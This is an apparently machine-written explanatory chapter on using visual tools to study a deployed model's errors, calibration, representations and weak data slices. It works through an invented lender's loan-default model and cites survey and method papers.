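# Using visual tools to understand what a trained model does on its data

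## What there is to look at once a model is in use

Visual analysis of trained models is the use of charts, tables and interactive displays to study what a machine-learning model does with the data it receives. A machine-learning model is a program that developers train by fitting it to past examples, rather than writing it rule by rule. After training, it turns new inputs into outputs. For example, it might name the object in a photograph, estimate the risk of a loan application, or answer a question with a paragraph of text. Nobody can read the reasons for an output directly from the millions of numbers inside a large model, so analysts study its behaviour. They plot where it makes mistakes, estimate which parts of an input influenced a prediction, and compare two models.

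This work belongs to visual analytics, the branch of computer science that combines automated analysis with interactive displays. Most of the field's research on models is about their outputs. In *Visualization of Machine Learning Models through Their Spatial and Temporal Listeners*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) coded 128 papers from the field's main conference and found that 93.8% displayed a model's outputs and 58.6% displayed its input data. In 69.5%, the purpose was to judge the model's performance. Language models did much of the coding and made some mistakes, so the percentages are not accurate to the decimal, but their ranking is almost certainly right.

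The charts are mostly of ordinary types, which can mislead a newcomer who is used to axes that show measured quantities. *Model Literacy* (2026), a paper on evaluating visual analytics systems, points out that a picture of model output may make no sense without some knowledge of how the model works. A bar labelled "income" might show what an applicant earns, or the result of a long calculation of how much income mattered to one prediction.

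### The record of a case

The example from here on is an invented lender with a model that estimates the chance that a borrower will default within twelve months. Before relying on the model, the lender had it score every application while loan officers kept deciding by the old rules, and nobody acted on the scores. A year later, the lender knew the outcomes of 10,000 scored applications, and 1,000 of those borrowers had defaulted.

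Each application is a case, made up of an input *x*, the model's output *f*(*x*) and, if known, the correct answer *y*, called the label. For one applicant, *x* might include an income of £31,000, a request for £8,000, existing debts and two missed payments in the past year. The output is a score of 0.27, the model's estimate of the chance of default. It becomes a decision only when the lender picks a cut-off.

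The lender's files contain metadata that the model never received, such as the date, the branch and whether the applicant applied by phone. An analyst can sort cases by this metadata to produce slices. A slice is a subset of cases that share a describable property, such as "applicants under 30" or "applications made by phone in March". The record should also include the model's version number, because an update can change an applicant's score, and a chart that mixes scores from two versions does not accurately describe either version.

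Labels cause the most trouble because they arrive late once a model is in use. When developers train a model to predict a known answer, they have a label for every training case. Wang, Liu and Zhang (2023), in *Visual Analytics For Machine Learning*, write a dataset as inputs *X* paired with annotations *Y*, but add that *Y* may not exist. For a model that predicts loan defaults, a borrower who defaults in month two supplies a label then, while one who pays on time supplies a label only when the twelve months are up. Three months after granting 1,000 loans, the lender may know of 30 defaults and have 970 open cases, so every label it has is "default". An analyst who computed an error rate from those 30 cases would learn nothing about the borrowers who were going to pay.

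Once the lender starts declining applicants with high scores, nobody will find out whether they would have repaid, so their cases will never have labels. The 10,000 cases don't have this particular gap because the officers ignored the scores when they granted the loans. They do have a milder one, because people turned away under the old rules are missing from the data.

Whether an analyst can see inside a model depends on who built it. Wang and colleagues, who surveyed 143 papers, distinguish a model's input and output data from its intermediate data, the values it computes between input and output. Almost every paper used inputs and outputs, but only some used intermediate values. Methods that don't need intermediate values are "model-agnostic", meaning they work on any model the analyst can query. This matters to firms that buy their models. In a 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the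 UK's Financial Conduct Authority, 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important came from outside suppliers, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). Only 24% of firms reported a deep understanding of those systems, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's own assurances. The survey used self-reports from about 100 firms.

### Before, during and after model building

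*A Survey of Visual Analytics Techniques for Machine Learning* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2020) provides the usual classification of the field. It sorts 259 papers, most of them from the preceding ten years, by stage of work. Before model building, analysts clean data and choose which inputs to use (37 papers). During model building, developers try to understand the model, diagnose its faults and improve its performance (78 papers). After model building, the model's users explore its output (144 papers).

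The "after" stage was already the largest, but it covered systems that served model users, such as subject experts, and did not show the model's inner workings. Many displayed what a model had found in a body of text. TextFlow, for example, draws the topics of a document collection as rivers that appear, merge and split over time. People use TextFlow to learn about the documents, and they have no list of correct topics to check the rivers against.

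Yuan and colleagues put the search for errors in their "during" category, under diagnosis, where they list 19 papers. One of these presents Squares, a display that draws each case as a small box, groups the boxes by predicted class, and fills each box solid if the prediction was right and striped if it was wrong. Squares needs only outputs and labels, and nothing from the training process, so the lender can use it a year after granting its loans, when both are available.

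The filing reflects what researchers wanted from diagnosis. *Towards Better Analysis of Machine Learning Models* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2017), an earlier survey by an overlapping team, divided the field into understanding, diagnosis and refinement. It used "diagnosis" to mean finding out why training had failed or fallen short, so that machine-learning experts could choose better inputs and train again. The stages therefore follow the purpose of the work, which is repair for developers and interpretation for users, more than the date of the data. An analyst of a deployed model has to do some of both, since a loan officer, for example, cannot make sense of a score without knowing how often such scores are wrong.

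Later surveys draw this division less sharply. Wang and colleagues combine checking input data and checking output data in a single task, "assess", which cuts across Yuan's stages. In *Understanding How Humans Inject Knowledge into Machine Learning Workflows through Visual Analytics*, Xing, Beaucamp and colleagues (2026) list error analysis among the things people do with deployed models, along with inspecting predictions and explanations, monitoring performance, detecting changes in the data and trying out what-if scenarios. Of the 184 papers they coded from 2016 to 2025, 64.1% dealt with development only, 20.1% with deployment only and 15.8% with both. By their rough estimate, the deployment-only share rose from about 10% in 2016–2018 to about 30% in 2022–2025, largely because users of language models adjust the prompt rather than the model. All 184 papers come from one academic conference,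 so these shares measure research attention and may be a poor guide to how analysts in firms spend their time.

### Who looks, and what they want to know

*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with roughly fifty people at about thirty organisations on how organisations use explanations in practice. Machine-learning engineers were the most common users, and they used explanations to debug. Domain experts, such as loan officers and content moderators, were the second most common. Explanations seldom reached the people a model's decisions affected.

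*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of empirical studies, describes how practitioners since 2023 have tailored the output of explanation tools to the people who will read it, whereas earlier users took the output unchanged. *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026), an interview study with engineers of news recommenders, cites earlier work that found engineers still used these tools mainly for debugging and model development.

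Developers want to know where the model performs badly and what to do about it. One data scientist told Bhatt and colleagues that a model might do as well with five inputs as with sixty. Another team could already measure how far each input had shifted since training, and wanted to compare that with how much each input influenced the model, since a large shift in an input the model barely uses is not urgent.

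The people who act on the output have a narrower question, which is whether to follow it in a particular case. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) describes their aim as appropriate trust, which includes distrusting the model when distrust is warranted. In banks, these people are often good with numbers but are not AI specialists, according to *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (Evite, Svetlova and Bucur, 2026), which draws on interviews with twenty finance professionals. They have little use for the mechanics of a neural network and need an explanation they can write in a file note or repeat to a regulator.

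Domain experts also check whether explanations of the model's output match their own reasoning. Bhatt and colleagues reported that organisations tended to treat expert judgement as the truth against which to grade an explanation. This practice is questionable, because an explanation that shows the model relying on something absurd may be an accurate account of a faulty model. Grading explanations by whether experts agree with them would reject such explanations, which are the most useful ones.

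Auditors ask whether the model is sound and whether anyone is monitoring it. Financial firms in Bhatt's interviews had to put every deployed model through an internal audit, and they wanted to test how much the output changes when an input changes slightly, since a large jump suggests an unstable model. *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* (2022) contrasts auditors and regulators, who usually understand how data and algorithms interact, with declined loan applicants, who may know nothing about lending or machine learning. Applicants want to know why the lender refused them and what would change the decision, so a display that satisfies an auditor can easily be useless to them.

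### Readable models and explanations added later

The lender can give these people reasons either by building a model that a person can read or by building whichever model predicts best and explaining it afterwards.

Evite and colleagues name scorecards, decision trees and short lists of rules as readable models that remain common in regulated credit, because auditors can follow them. A more flexible kind is the generalized additive model, which gives each input its own curve and adds up the heights of the curves. For the loan model, with *p* as the chance of default, it would take the form

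log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b* + *f*₁(income) + *f*₂(debts) + *f*₃(missed payments) + …

The left-hand side is the log-odds of default, a rescaling of *p* that can take any value, and *b* is a constant. Each *f* can take whatever shape fits the data. The curves and *b* make up the whole model, so an analyst can plot every curve, read off its height for a given applicant, and add the heights to *b* to reproduce the score.

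Other models don't allow this. Gradient boosting adds together the outputs of many decision trees, often hundreds, and while a person can read any one tree, nobody can follow them all combined. It was the most common model type in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms, with 32% of all reported uses. For such models, analysts use post-hoc explanations, which are accounts of a model's behaviour that a separate method produces after training, without changing the model. Of the surveyed firms that used AI, 81% used some method of explanation.

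The most popular methods are feature attributions, which give each part of an input a number for how much it contributed to one prediction. For example, missed payments might add 0.12 to an applicant's score and a steady income might subtract 0.04. In the Bank's survey, 64% of firms using AI relied on Shapley values, which average an input's effect over every order in which the inputs could be added.

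A post-hoc explanation can sound plausible without being faithful, that is, without accurately reflecting what drives the model's output. Evite and colleagues describe banks experimenting with language models that turn attribution scores into prose for call-centre staff. If the scores rank missed payments highest but the prose gives low income as the main reason, the customer hears a plausible but false explanation. *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026) draws on a survey of 43 researchers and practitioners to point out that readable models avoid this problem, because the explanation and the model are the same object. Eighteen of those surveyed used readable models, and nine of the eighteen also used post-hoc methods.

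The usual reason for accepting the risk is that a readable model may predict less accurately when the data are complex. The size of the loss varies, and Evite and colleagues point to work by Dessain and co-authors in which some readable financial models lost very little accuracy. The lender could measure the loss on its own data by training both kinds of model and comparing them. In the example it has chosen gradient boosting, so every explanation of the model's scores will be post-hoc.

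Even a faithful explanation doesn't help if its reader misunderstands it. Experiments with users can measure whether people understand a model and whether they rely on it too much. In a forward simulation test, people use explanations to predict the model's output on new cases. A loan officer who understands the model should be able to guess which of the next ten applicants it will rate as risky. Overreliance is accepting a model's output when it is wrong, as when the officer declines a sound borrower because the model rated them as risky.

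### What the analyst will ask

With 10,000 labelled cases on the screen, the lender's analyst first checks which defaults the model missed, which good borrowers it rated as risky, and whether 27 in 100 people with a score of 0.27 default. These checks need only scores and labels, and the results limit how far anyone should trust later findings. The analyst then checks whether the errors are concentrated in some slice of the data, and whether that pattern would hold on fresh cases.

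The analyst then turns to individual applicants and asks which inputs raised the applicant's score and what would have to change for it to fall below the cut-off. If the lender also runs a model that reads scanned payslips or applicants' letters, the analyst asks which region of the scan or which words in the letter decided the result.

The model will change. When a supplier offers a new version, the lender can look at the applicants on whom the two versions disagree and check which version is right. If the lender hands document checks to an AI agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps by calling other software, the lender can look at what the agent did at each step. As months pass, the lender can also check whether applicants still resemble the 10,000 and whether a given income still goes with the same risk.

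The last questions are whether the loan officers read these displays correctly, and whether the displays help them make better lending decisions than the score alone.

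## Reading a model's errors and confidence across a dataset

The lender's model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, so the analyst needs a cut-off before counting errors. With the cut-off at 0.5, a score of 0.5 or more counts as a prediction of default. The analyst then checks each prediction against whether the borrower defaulted, which sorts the 10,000 cases into four groups. A table of the four counts is called a confusion matrix.

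| | Model predicted default | Model predicted no default |
|---|---|---|
| Borrower defaulted | 600 | 400 |
| Borrower repaid | 300 | 8,700 |

The model was right about 600 + 8,700 = 9,300 borrowers, an accuracy of 93%. That is only three percentage points better than predicting "no default" for everyone, which would be right 90% of the time because only 1,000 of the borrowers defaulted.

Recall and precision are more useful when one outcome is rare. Recall is the share of actual defaults that the model caught, here 600 out of 1,000, or 60%. The "no default" rule has a recall of zero. Precision is the share of the model's predicted defaults that actually happened, here 600 out of 900, or 67%. Some software divides each cell of the matrix by its row total and some by its column total, so the cell for caught defaults may show 60% or 67%. An analyst has to check which one is shown.

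Precision also depends on how common default is. Suppose the lender used the same model on 10,000 safer customers, of whom 200 default. If the model still catches 60% of defaults and raises a false alarm on one sound borrower in thirty, it will catch 120 defaults and raise about 327 false alarms. Precision drops to 27%, although the model is no worse at distinguishing defaulters from sound borrowers.

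Most displays of such errors are designed for the experts who build models. In *Supporting End-User Understanding of Classification Errors*, Beauxis-Aussalet, van Doorn and Hardman replaced the matrix with simplified bar charts for people who only use a model's output, such as the lender's loan officers.

### Moving the cut-off

The lender can put the cut-off wherever it likes. A lower one catches more defaults and raises more false alarms.

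| Cut-off | Defaults caught | Defaults missed | False alarms | Recall | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90 | 910 | 10 | 9% | 90% | 90.8% |
| 0.7 | 300 | 700 | 100 | 30% | 75% | 92.0% |
| 0.5 | 600 | 400 | 300 | 60% | 67% | 93.0% |
| 0.3 | 780 | 220 | 620 | 78% | 56% | 91.6% |
| 0.1 | 930 | 70 | 1,470 | 93% | 39% | 84.6% |

Accuracy is highest at a cut-off of 0.5, but it gives both kinds of error the same weight. Suppose a default costs the lender £5,000 and turning away a sound borrower costs £500 in lost interest. At a cut-off of 0.5, the errors cost 400 × £5,000 + 300 × £500 = £2.15 million. At 0.1 they cost about £1.09 million, the lowest figure in the table, even though accuracy there is lower than that of the "no default" rule, which would cost £5 million.

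The lender could also calculate the best cut-off directly. Lending to someone with a chance *p* of default loses £5,000 × *p* on average, and declining them loses £500 × (1 − *p*). These losses are equal at *p* = 1/11, or about 0.09, so the lender should decline anyone with a higher chance of default. But this calculation assumes the score is a real probability, which it may not be.

### Checking scores against outcomes

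A model is calibrated if its scores match how often the outcome happens. In symbols, P(*y* = 1 | *f*(*x*) = *s*) = *s*, so among applicants with a score of 0.8, 80% default. Few applicants share exactly the same score, so the analyst groups the scores into ranges, or bins, and computes the average score and the share of defaults in each.

| Score range | Cases | Average score | Defaults | Share that defaulted |
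|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9–1.0 | 100 | 0.94 | 90 | 90% |
| 0.7–0.9 | 300 | 0.80 | 210 | 70% |
| 0.5–0.7 | 500 | 0.60 | 300 | 60% |
| 0.3–0.5 | 500 | 0.39 | 180 | 36% |
| 0.1–0.3 | 1,000 | 0.17 | 150 | 15% |
| 0–0.1 | 7,600 | 0.01 | 70 | 0.9% |

A calibration plot, or reliability diagram, has one point per bin, with the average score on the horizontal axis and the share of cases that defaulted on the vertical axis. If the model is calibrated, the points lie close to the diagonal. Here, 240 of the 300 cases with scores near 0.8 should have defaulted, but only 210 did, so the model is overconfident in that range and the point for those cases lies ten percentage points below the diagonal.

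On some calibration plots, the horizontal axis instead shows the model's confidence in whichever class it predicted. There, an applicant with a predicted 0.27 chance of default appears at 0.73, as a fairly confident prediction of repayment. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) advises readers to check the axis labels for this reason.

An accurate model can still be poorly calibrated. *Calibrate* (Xenopoulos, Rulff and colleagues, 2022) compares two image classifiers of the same design, and the slightly more accurate one has a much larger gap between its confidence and how often it is right.

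A gap can arise by chance when a bin has few cases. With 210 defaults among 300 cases, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 65% to 75%, so chance alone would rarely produce a gap of ten points. With 7 defaults among 10 cases, the observed rate is also 70%, but the interval runs from about 35% to 93%. A plot that marks both bins with identical dots hides this difference. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) lists the usual remedies: scaling each marker by the number of cases, adding a histogram of the scores, or drawing confidence intervals.

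The choice of bins can also change the plot. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) plots three months of daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 bins. The three plots look drastically different, and the one with ten bins has a sharp spike near 0.25 caused by a sparsely filled bin. Xenopoulos and colleagues give an example in which bins of equal width show poor calibration between 0.5 and 0.9, while bins with equal numbers of cases make the same model look well calibrated. For the lender, ten bins of 1,000 borrowers each would put everyone with a score above about 0.5 into a single bin, and the ten-point gap near 0.8 would shrink to a few points.

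Errors can cancel within a wide bin. In the table, 300 of the 500 borrowers between 0.5 and 0.7 defaulted, which matches their average score exactly. But the scores in each half of that bin could still be off by about eleven points, if 66% of the borrowers between 0.5 and 0.6 defaulted and only 54% of those between 0.6 and 0.7 did. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) proves that, apart from sampling noise, binning can only lower the measured calibration error. Narrower bins increase the noise, and using four times as many roughly halves the signal-to-noise ratio in a test for miscalibration. So an analyst who checked the score of 0.27 with a bin from 0.25 to 0.29 would have a more relevant group of borrowers but a less certain estimate.

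Dimitriadis and colleagues avoid choosing bins by assuming that a higher score never means a lower risk. Their method sorts the cases by score and starts with each outcome, 1 for default and 0 for repayment, as its own estimate. Wherever an estimate is higher than the next one, the method replaces both with their average, and it repeats this until the estimates no longer fall at any point. For example, outcomes of 0, 1, 0, 1 become 0, ½, ½, 1. The merged groups serve as bins, so two analysts with the same data get the same plot. They also shade a band around the diagonal to show how far a perfectly calibrated model's curve would stray by chance. For the lender's borrowers between 0.5 and 0.7, the method would merge the two halves into one flat step at 60%, a sign that scores in that range do not rank borrowers by risk.

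Many reports reduce the plot to a single number, the expected calibration error. It is the average gap between score and outcome, weighted by the number of cases in each bin:

ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *N*) × |share that defaultedᵦ − average scoreᵦ|

Here *n*ᵦ is the number of cases in bin *b*, and *N* is the total. For the lender, it comes to 0.0075, or less than one percentage point. This looks excellent only because 7,600 of the borrowers have scores near zero, where the model can hardly be far off. The largest gap in any bin, 0.10, is more informative if the lender's decisions concern risky applicants.

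Nor does calibration make a model useful. A model that gave every applicant a score of 0.10 would be perfectly calibrated on these data and could not tell any borrower from another. Dimitriadis and colleagues separate the two qualities by splitting up the Brier score, which is the average of (score − outcome)², with lower values better:

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

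Uncertainty is the Brier score of the constant model, here 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Discrimination is how much the model lowers the Brier score from there by separating defaulters from other borrowers, once its predictions are corrected for calibration. Miscalibration is how much higher the model's Brier score is without that correction. If every borrower had the average score of their row in the table, the model's Brier score would be 0.0004 − 0.0396 + 0.09 = 0.0508. The improvement over the constant model comes from discrimination. Recalibrating the scores would lower the Brier score by only 0.0004 overall, though it would still matter to an applicant with a score near 0.8.

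### Keeping single cases in view

The matrix shows 400 missed defaults, but the model's scores for those borrowers varied. According to the score table, 180 of them had scores between 0.3 and 0.5, and a lower cut-off would have caught them. Another 150 had scores between 0.1 and 0.3. The other 70 had scores below 0.1, which means the model was confident and wrong, and no sensible cut-off would have caught them.

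Those 70 are the ones to read. Perhaps many of them list no existing debts because one branch left the field blank, which would be a fault in the data. Some may be mislabeled. For example, the lender's system may have recorded a borrower who paid on time as a defaulter after a bank transfer failed.

Several tools let the analyst do this quickly by connecting a summary to its cases. ModelTracker, which Xenopoulos and colleagues describe as a forerunner of their own work, places one small box per case along a line according to its score. Squares, with its solid and striped boxes, extends the idea to models with more than two classes. In *Squares*, Ren, Amershi and colleagues objected that existing tools separated a model's performance from the data behind it. They designed their display so that practitioners could estimate the usual performance measures from the boxes while seeing how the scores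 in each class were spread. With 10,000 borrowers, most of the boxes would be correct predictions of repayment, so the lender's analyst would probably filter those out first.

Calibrate, the tool by Xenopoulos and colleagues, does the same for calibration plots. When the analyst drags across a range of scores, the tool lists the cases in that range and draws a confusion matrix for them alone. The lender's analyst could select the range from 0.7 to 0.9 and read the applications of the 90 people who repaid. The tool also redraws the plot for part of the data, such as applicants in one income range. This helps when a model is overconfident about one group and underconfident about another, because the two errors can cancel in the overall plot.

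Confusion matrices become hard to read as the number of classes grows, because a model with 100 classes needs 10,000 cells. *Neo* (2021) arranges related classes in a hierarchy that the analyst can collapse or expand. *MultiCaM-Vis* (Dilawer and Humayoun, 2023) places the classes around a circle and links those that the model confuses. Pointing at a class shows the images the model got wrong for that class. For models that attach several labels to one document, *MLMC* (2025) compares classifiers label by label instead of using a matrix. The usability studies had six participants for *MLMC* and twelve for *MultiCaM-Vis*. Studies this small can show that a tool is usable, but not that analysts find more errors with it.

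### Maps of a model's representations

The lender's letter-reading model is a neural network that turns each letter into a long list of numbers, say 768 of them, before it gives an answer. This list is the letter's representation. Letters that the model treats as similar have similar representations. A projection is a two-dimensional map of these representations, meant to place similar letters near each other. The analyst colours each point by whether the prediction was right and looks for clumps of errors, which might reveal a group of letters on which the model often fails.

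The oldest common method, principal component analysis (PCA), finds the two directions in which the data vary most and plots each case's position along them. Two newer methods, t-SNE and UMAP, concentrate on keeping neighbours together. In t-SNE, the similarity of case *j* to case *i* is

*p*(*j*|*i*) = exp(−*d*ᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−*d*ᵢₖ² / 2σᵢ²)

where *d*ᵢⱼ is the distance between their representations and the sum runs over every case *k* other than *i*. The method chooses a separate width σᵢ for each case so that all cases have about the same effective number of neighbours. The analyst sets that number, the perplexity. The method then averages the similarities in the two directions, defines a similarity between points on the map that falls off as 1 / (1 + distance²), and moves the points around until the two sets of similarities agree as well as it can manage. UMAP instead links each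 case to a fixed number of nearest neighbours and arranges the map to respect those links. A poster, *Reviewer #2* (2025), attributes most of the difference between the two methods to how they place the points, and little of it to how they model relationships in the data.

The size of a cluster in a t-SNE map means little, because the formula gives cases in a sparse region a large σᵢ and cases in a dense region a small one, which evens out the difference in density. Distances between clusters are also unreliable, because the method penalises a map mainly for separating neighbours. A pair of cases with almost no similarity adds almost nothing to the penalty, whether the map puts them fairly far apart or at opposite edges.

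Even the gap between two clusters may be misleading. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) prove in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that the same picture of cleanly separated clusters can come from strongly clustered data or from data with almost no clusters. They rely on the fact that adding a constant *C* to every squared distance leaves the map unchanged, because each term in the formula gains the same factor, exp(−*C* / 2σᵢ²), which cancels between top and bottom. Suppose squared distances are 1 within two groups and 9 between them, so the groups are three times as far apart as their members. Adding 100 makes the squared distances 101 and 109. The groups are now only 4% farther apart than their members, but the map is the same.

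A map may also hide outliers. In a sample of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, Bergam and colleagues found that t-SNE mixed the fraudulent records in with the others, while PCA kept most of them apart. t-SNE gives every record a fixed minimum total similarity to the other records, however remote it is, so it has to place even an extreme outlier close to something.

*Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) disagrees. It rates the two methods as suitable for finding outliers, citing a user study by Xia and co-authors in which they worked best for that task. The two results may concern different tasks. People in such studies typically judge whether a point belongs to a cluster on the map, so the map only needs to place an outlier just outside a cluster. A fraud analyst, however, wants to know which cases are extreme in the original data.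 For that purpose the evidence favours PCA, or simply sorting the cases by their distance from the rest.

For other tasks, Jeon and colleagues agree with the mathematics, recommending t-SNE and UMAP for finding neighbours and clusters, and PCA or a related method, multidimensional scaling, for judging distances, densities and how well classes separate. People often map a model's representations to judge this separation. Because t-SNE and UMAP exaggerate it, they can make the model look more certain of its classes than it is.

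Jeon and colleagues reviewed 136 visual analytics papers that used projections. t-SNE appeared in 75 and UMAP in 31, often for unsuitable tasks, and 44% of the papers gave no reason for their choice of method. About half of the uses of PCA and multidimensional scaling were also unsuitable. They judged suitability by method alone because hardly any paper reported its settings, so some of the uses they counted as unsuitable may have been harmless. They also interviewed twelve researchers who regularly used projections. Five found it hard to pick a final map because the results changed so much with the settings, and three said they used UMAP because reviewers might criticize another method. Researchers outside visual analytics rely less on t-SNE and UMAP. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that researchers in biology, chemistry, physics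 and business used simple linear projections such as PCA far more often than either method.

A better algorithm would solve only part of the problem. *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization* (Snoeck, Bergam and Verma, 2025) treats the data as a network that links each case to its neighbours, and examines how many dimensions a map needs to keep neighbours close and other cases farther away. For nearly all possible networks, that number grows with the logarithm of the number of cases, so a flat map of a large dataset has to get some neighbours wrong. Real data may be more orderly than a typical network, but the result also holds for networks with clear clusters.

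Analysts can measure a map's distortion by counting how many of each case's 15 nearest neighbours on the map are also among its 15 nearest in the original data. Another measure, normalised stress, divides the sum of the squared differences between original and map distances by the sum of the squared original distances. *How Scale Breaks "Normalized Stress" and KL Divergence* (2025) points out that this measure depends on the map's scale. If three cases have pairwise distances of 1, 1 and 2, a perfect map has a stress of 0. Doubling the map's size changes the distances to 2, 2 and 4 and raises the stress to (1 + 1 + 4) / (1 + 1 + 4) = 1, although the cases' relative positions are the same. An analyst comparing two methods should therefore rescale each map to the size that gives it the lowest stress.

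A single quality score for a whole map can also hide a region that is badly wrong. *t-viSNE* (Chatzimparmpas, Martins and Kerren, 2020) presents an interactive tool that shows how well each part of a t-SNE map preserves distances and neighbourhoods, and how dense the points were in the original data.

Suppose the lender's map of 2,000 letters has a clump of 60 points, most of them errors. The analyst can redraw the map with another perplexity and another random start to see whether the clump still appears, then use the original 768 numbers to find the 15 nearest neighbours of each letter in the clump. If on average only two of the 15 are also in the clump, it is probably an artefact of the map. If 13 are, the model represents these letters similarly, and the analyst can read them to find out what they have in common.

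## Finding groups of cases where the model fails, and checking them

The loan model was wrong about 700 of the 10,000 borrowers. Those errors may be spread evenly, or they may be much more common among some kinds of applicants. If the lender finds such a group, it can collect more data on those applicants, correct the model, or send their applications to a loan officer.

The usual measure of a weak slice is the performance gap, which is accuracy on all cases minus accuracy on the slice. Suppose 200 of the borrowers were self-employed and applied by phone, and the model was wrong about 50 of them. Its accuracy is 0.75 on this slice and 0.93 on all cases, so the gap is 0.93 − 0.75 = 0.18.

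| Slice | Cases | Errors | Error rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All borrowers | 10,000 | 700 | 7.0% | 0 |
| Self-employed | 1,200 | 110 | 9.2% | 0.02 |
| Applied by phone | 2,500 | 190 | 7.6% | 0.01 |
| Self-employed and applied by phone | 200 | 50 | 25.0% | 0.18 |

The weakness appears only when both conditions are met. Self-employed borrowers who applied in other ways had an error rate of only 6%. Separate bar charts of errors by type of employment and by method of application would not reveal the problem, and an analyst would have to think of the combination before checking it.

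A slice can also have a higher error rate simply because more of its borrowers default. The loan model misses 40% of defaults but raises a false alarm on only 3.3% of the borrowers who repay. If 30% of the borrowers in a slice default, the expected error rate is 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 3.3%, or about 14%, even if both rates are the same in that slice as in the rest of the data. The analyst should therefore compare recall and false-alarm rates as well as accuracy.

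### Searching a table for weak combinations

A table with ten columns of five values each has 50 slices with one condition, 1,125 with two and 15,000 with three. The number grows quickly with more columns. *Divisi* (Sivaraman, Li and Perer, 2025) counts more than 1.3 million slices of up to three conditions in a table with 100 yes-or-no columns. Columns such as income have too many values to search directly, so the analyst first divides them into ranges.

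Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, describe a program that finds the worst slices without counting every combination. It ranks them by a score that rewards a high error rate and penalises a small size:

score = α × (slice error rate / overall error rate − 1) − (1 − α) × (number of cases / slice size − 1)

The analyst chooses the weight α, which can be above 0 and up to 1. The whole dataset always scores zero, and the program returns only slices that score above zero. It also ignores slices smaller than 32 cases or 1% of the data, whichever is larger, so the lender's minimum is 100 cases.

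The score depends heavily on the weight α. For the self-employed phone applicants, the error term is 25/7 − 1 = 2.57 and the size term is 10,000/200 − 1 = 49. With α at 0.5, the slice scores about −23. At 0.95, the value in most of Sagadeeva and Boehm's experiments, it scores −0.007 and just misses the list. At 0.99, it scores 2.06. An analyst who tries only one weight and gets an empty list therefore can't conclude that the model has no weak slices.

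The search begins with slices defined by a single condition and drops those with too few cases. It then combines the remaining slices to form slices with two conditions, then three, and so on, updating its list of the worst slices at each level. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) applies the same steps to photographs of people, using metadata such as gender and how much of the person is hidden.

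Adding a condition can only remove cases, so a slice never has more cases or more errors than the slices it was built from. If only 90 borrowers live abroad, the program can skip every combination that includes living abroad. If the 3,000 homeowners account for only 8 errors, any slice of at least 100 homeowners has an error rate of at most 8%. That is too close to the average to outweigh the size penalty, so the program can also skip every combination that includes owning a home.

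Even with these shortcuts, the program still finds the slices with the highest scores. On an online-advertising dataset with 192 million rows, Sagadeeva and Boehm searched combinations of up to six conditions in under 45 minutes on a cluster of computers. Only 209 of the dataset's roughly 76 million column values were common enough to meet the minimum size. Datasets with strongly correlated columns were harder to search because many combinations remained large, and on three datasets they had to stop at three or four conditions.

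An earlier program, Slice Finder, saves time by not subdividing a slice that is already bad enough. Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis, in *Looking for Trouble*, object that a narrower slice inside it may be much worse. Their own program, DivExplorer, measures every slice above a minimum size. It reports each slice's "divergence", the rate of some outcome in that slice minus the overall rate. The outcome can be any type of error, so the lender could search separately for missed defaults and for false alarms.

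Pastor and colleagues' main example is COMPAS, a commercial system that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend within two years. Among people who did not reoffend, it rated 8.8% as high risk. For the African-American men aged 25 to 45 in this group who had more than three prior offences, the rate was 30.8%, a divergence of 0.22. Pastor and colleagues used Shapley values to divide this divergence among the four conditions. Prior offences contributed most, followed by race, and sex contributed little.

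Adding a condition can also remove most of a divergence. For African-American men as a whole, the false-positive rate was 6.2 percentage points above average, but for those with no prior offences it was 0.9 points above. A search that stopped at the larger group would not have revealed this difference.

To test whether single columns can be misleading, Pastor and colleagues generated 50,000 artificial cases with ten random yes-or-no columns. They then flipped half of the labels in cases where the first three columns had the same value. Taken one at a time, those three columns looked less suspicious than some columns unrelated to the errors, and the problem was visible only when columns were combined.

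Dividing a column such as income into narrower ranges never hides a divergence from the overall error rate. The error rate for a wide range is an average of the rates for its parts, so at least one part must diverge at least as much as the wide range does. But narrower ranges give noisier error rates, as narrow bins do in a calibration plot.

### Starting from individual errors

Complete searches become slow when a table has hundreds or thousands of columns. Divisi, the program by Sivaraman and colleagues, saves time by starting from a sample of cases, 100 by default. For each case, it scores every slice that is defined by one condition and contains the case, then keeps the best 50. It extends those with a second condition that the case also meets, keeps the best 50 again, and continues this way up to three conditions.

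This works because a large slice is likely to contain at least one of the starting cases. The self-employed phone applicants make up 2% of borrowers, so the chance that 100 starting cases include one of them is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. If the analyst samples only from the model's errors, the chance rises above 99.9%, because the slice holds 50 of the 700 errors. The search can still miss a slice in a very wide table if the slice's conditions look unremarkable on their own and the search drops them early. Divisi was up to about 100 times faster than a complete search on 200,000 reviews with 2,000 columns derived from their words.

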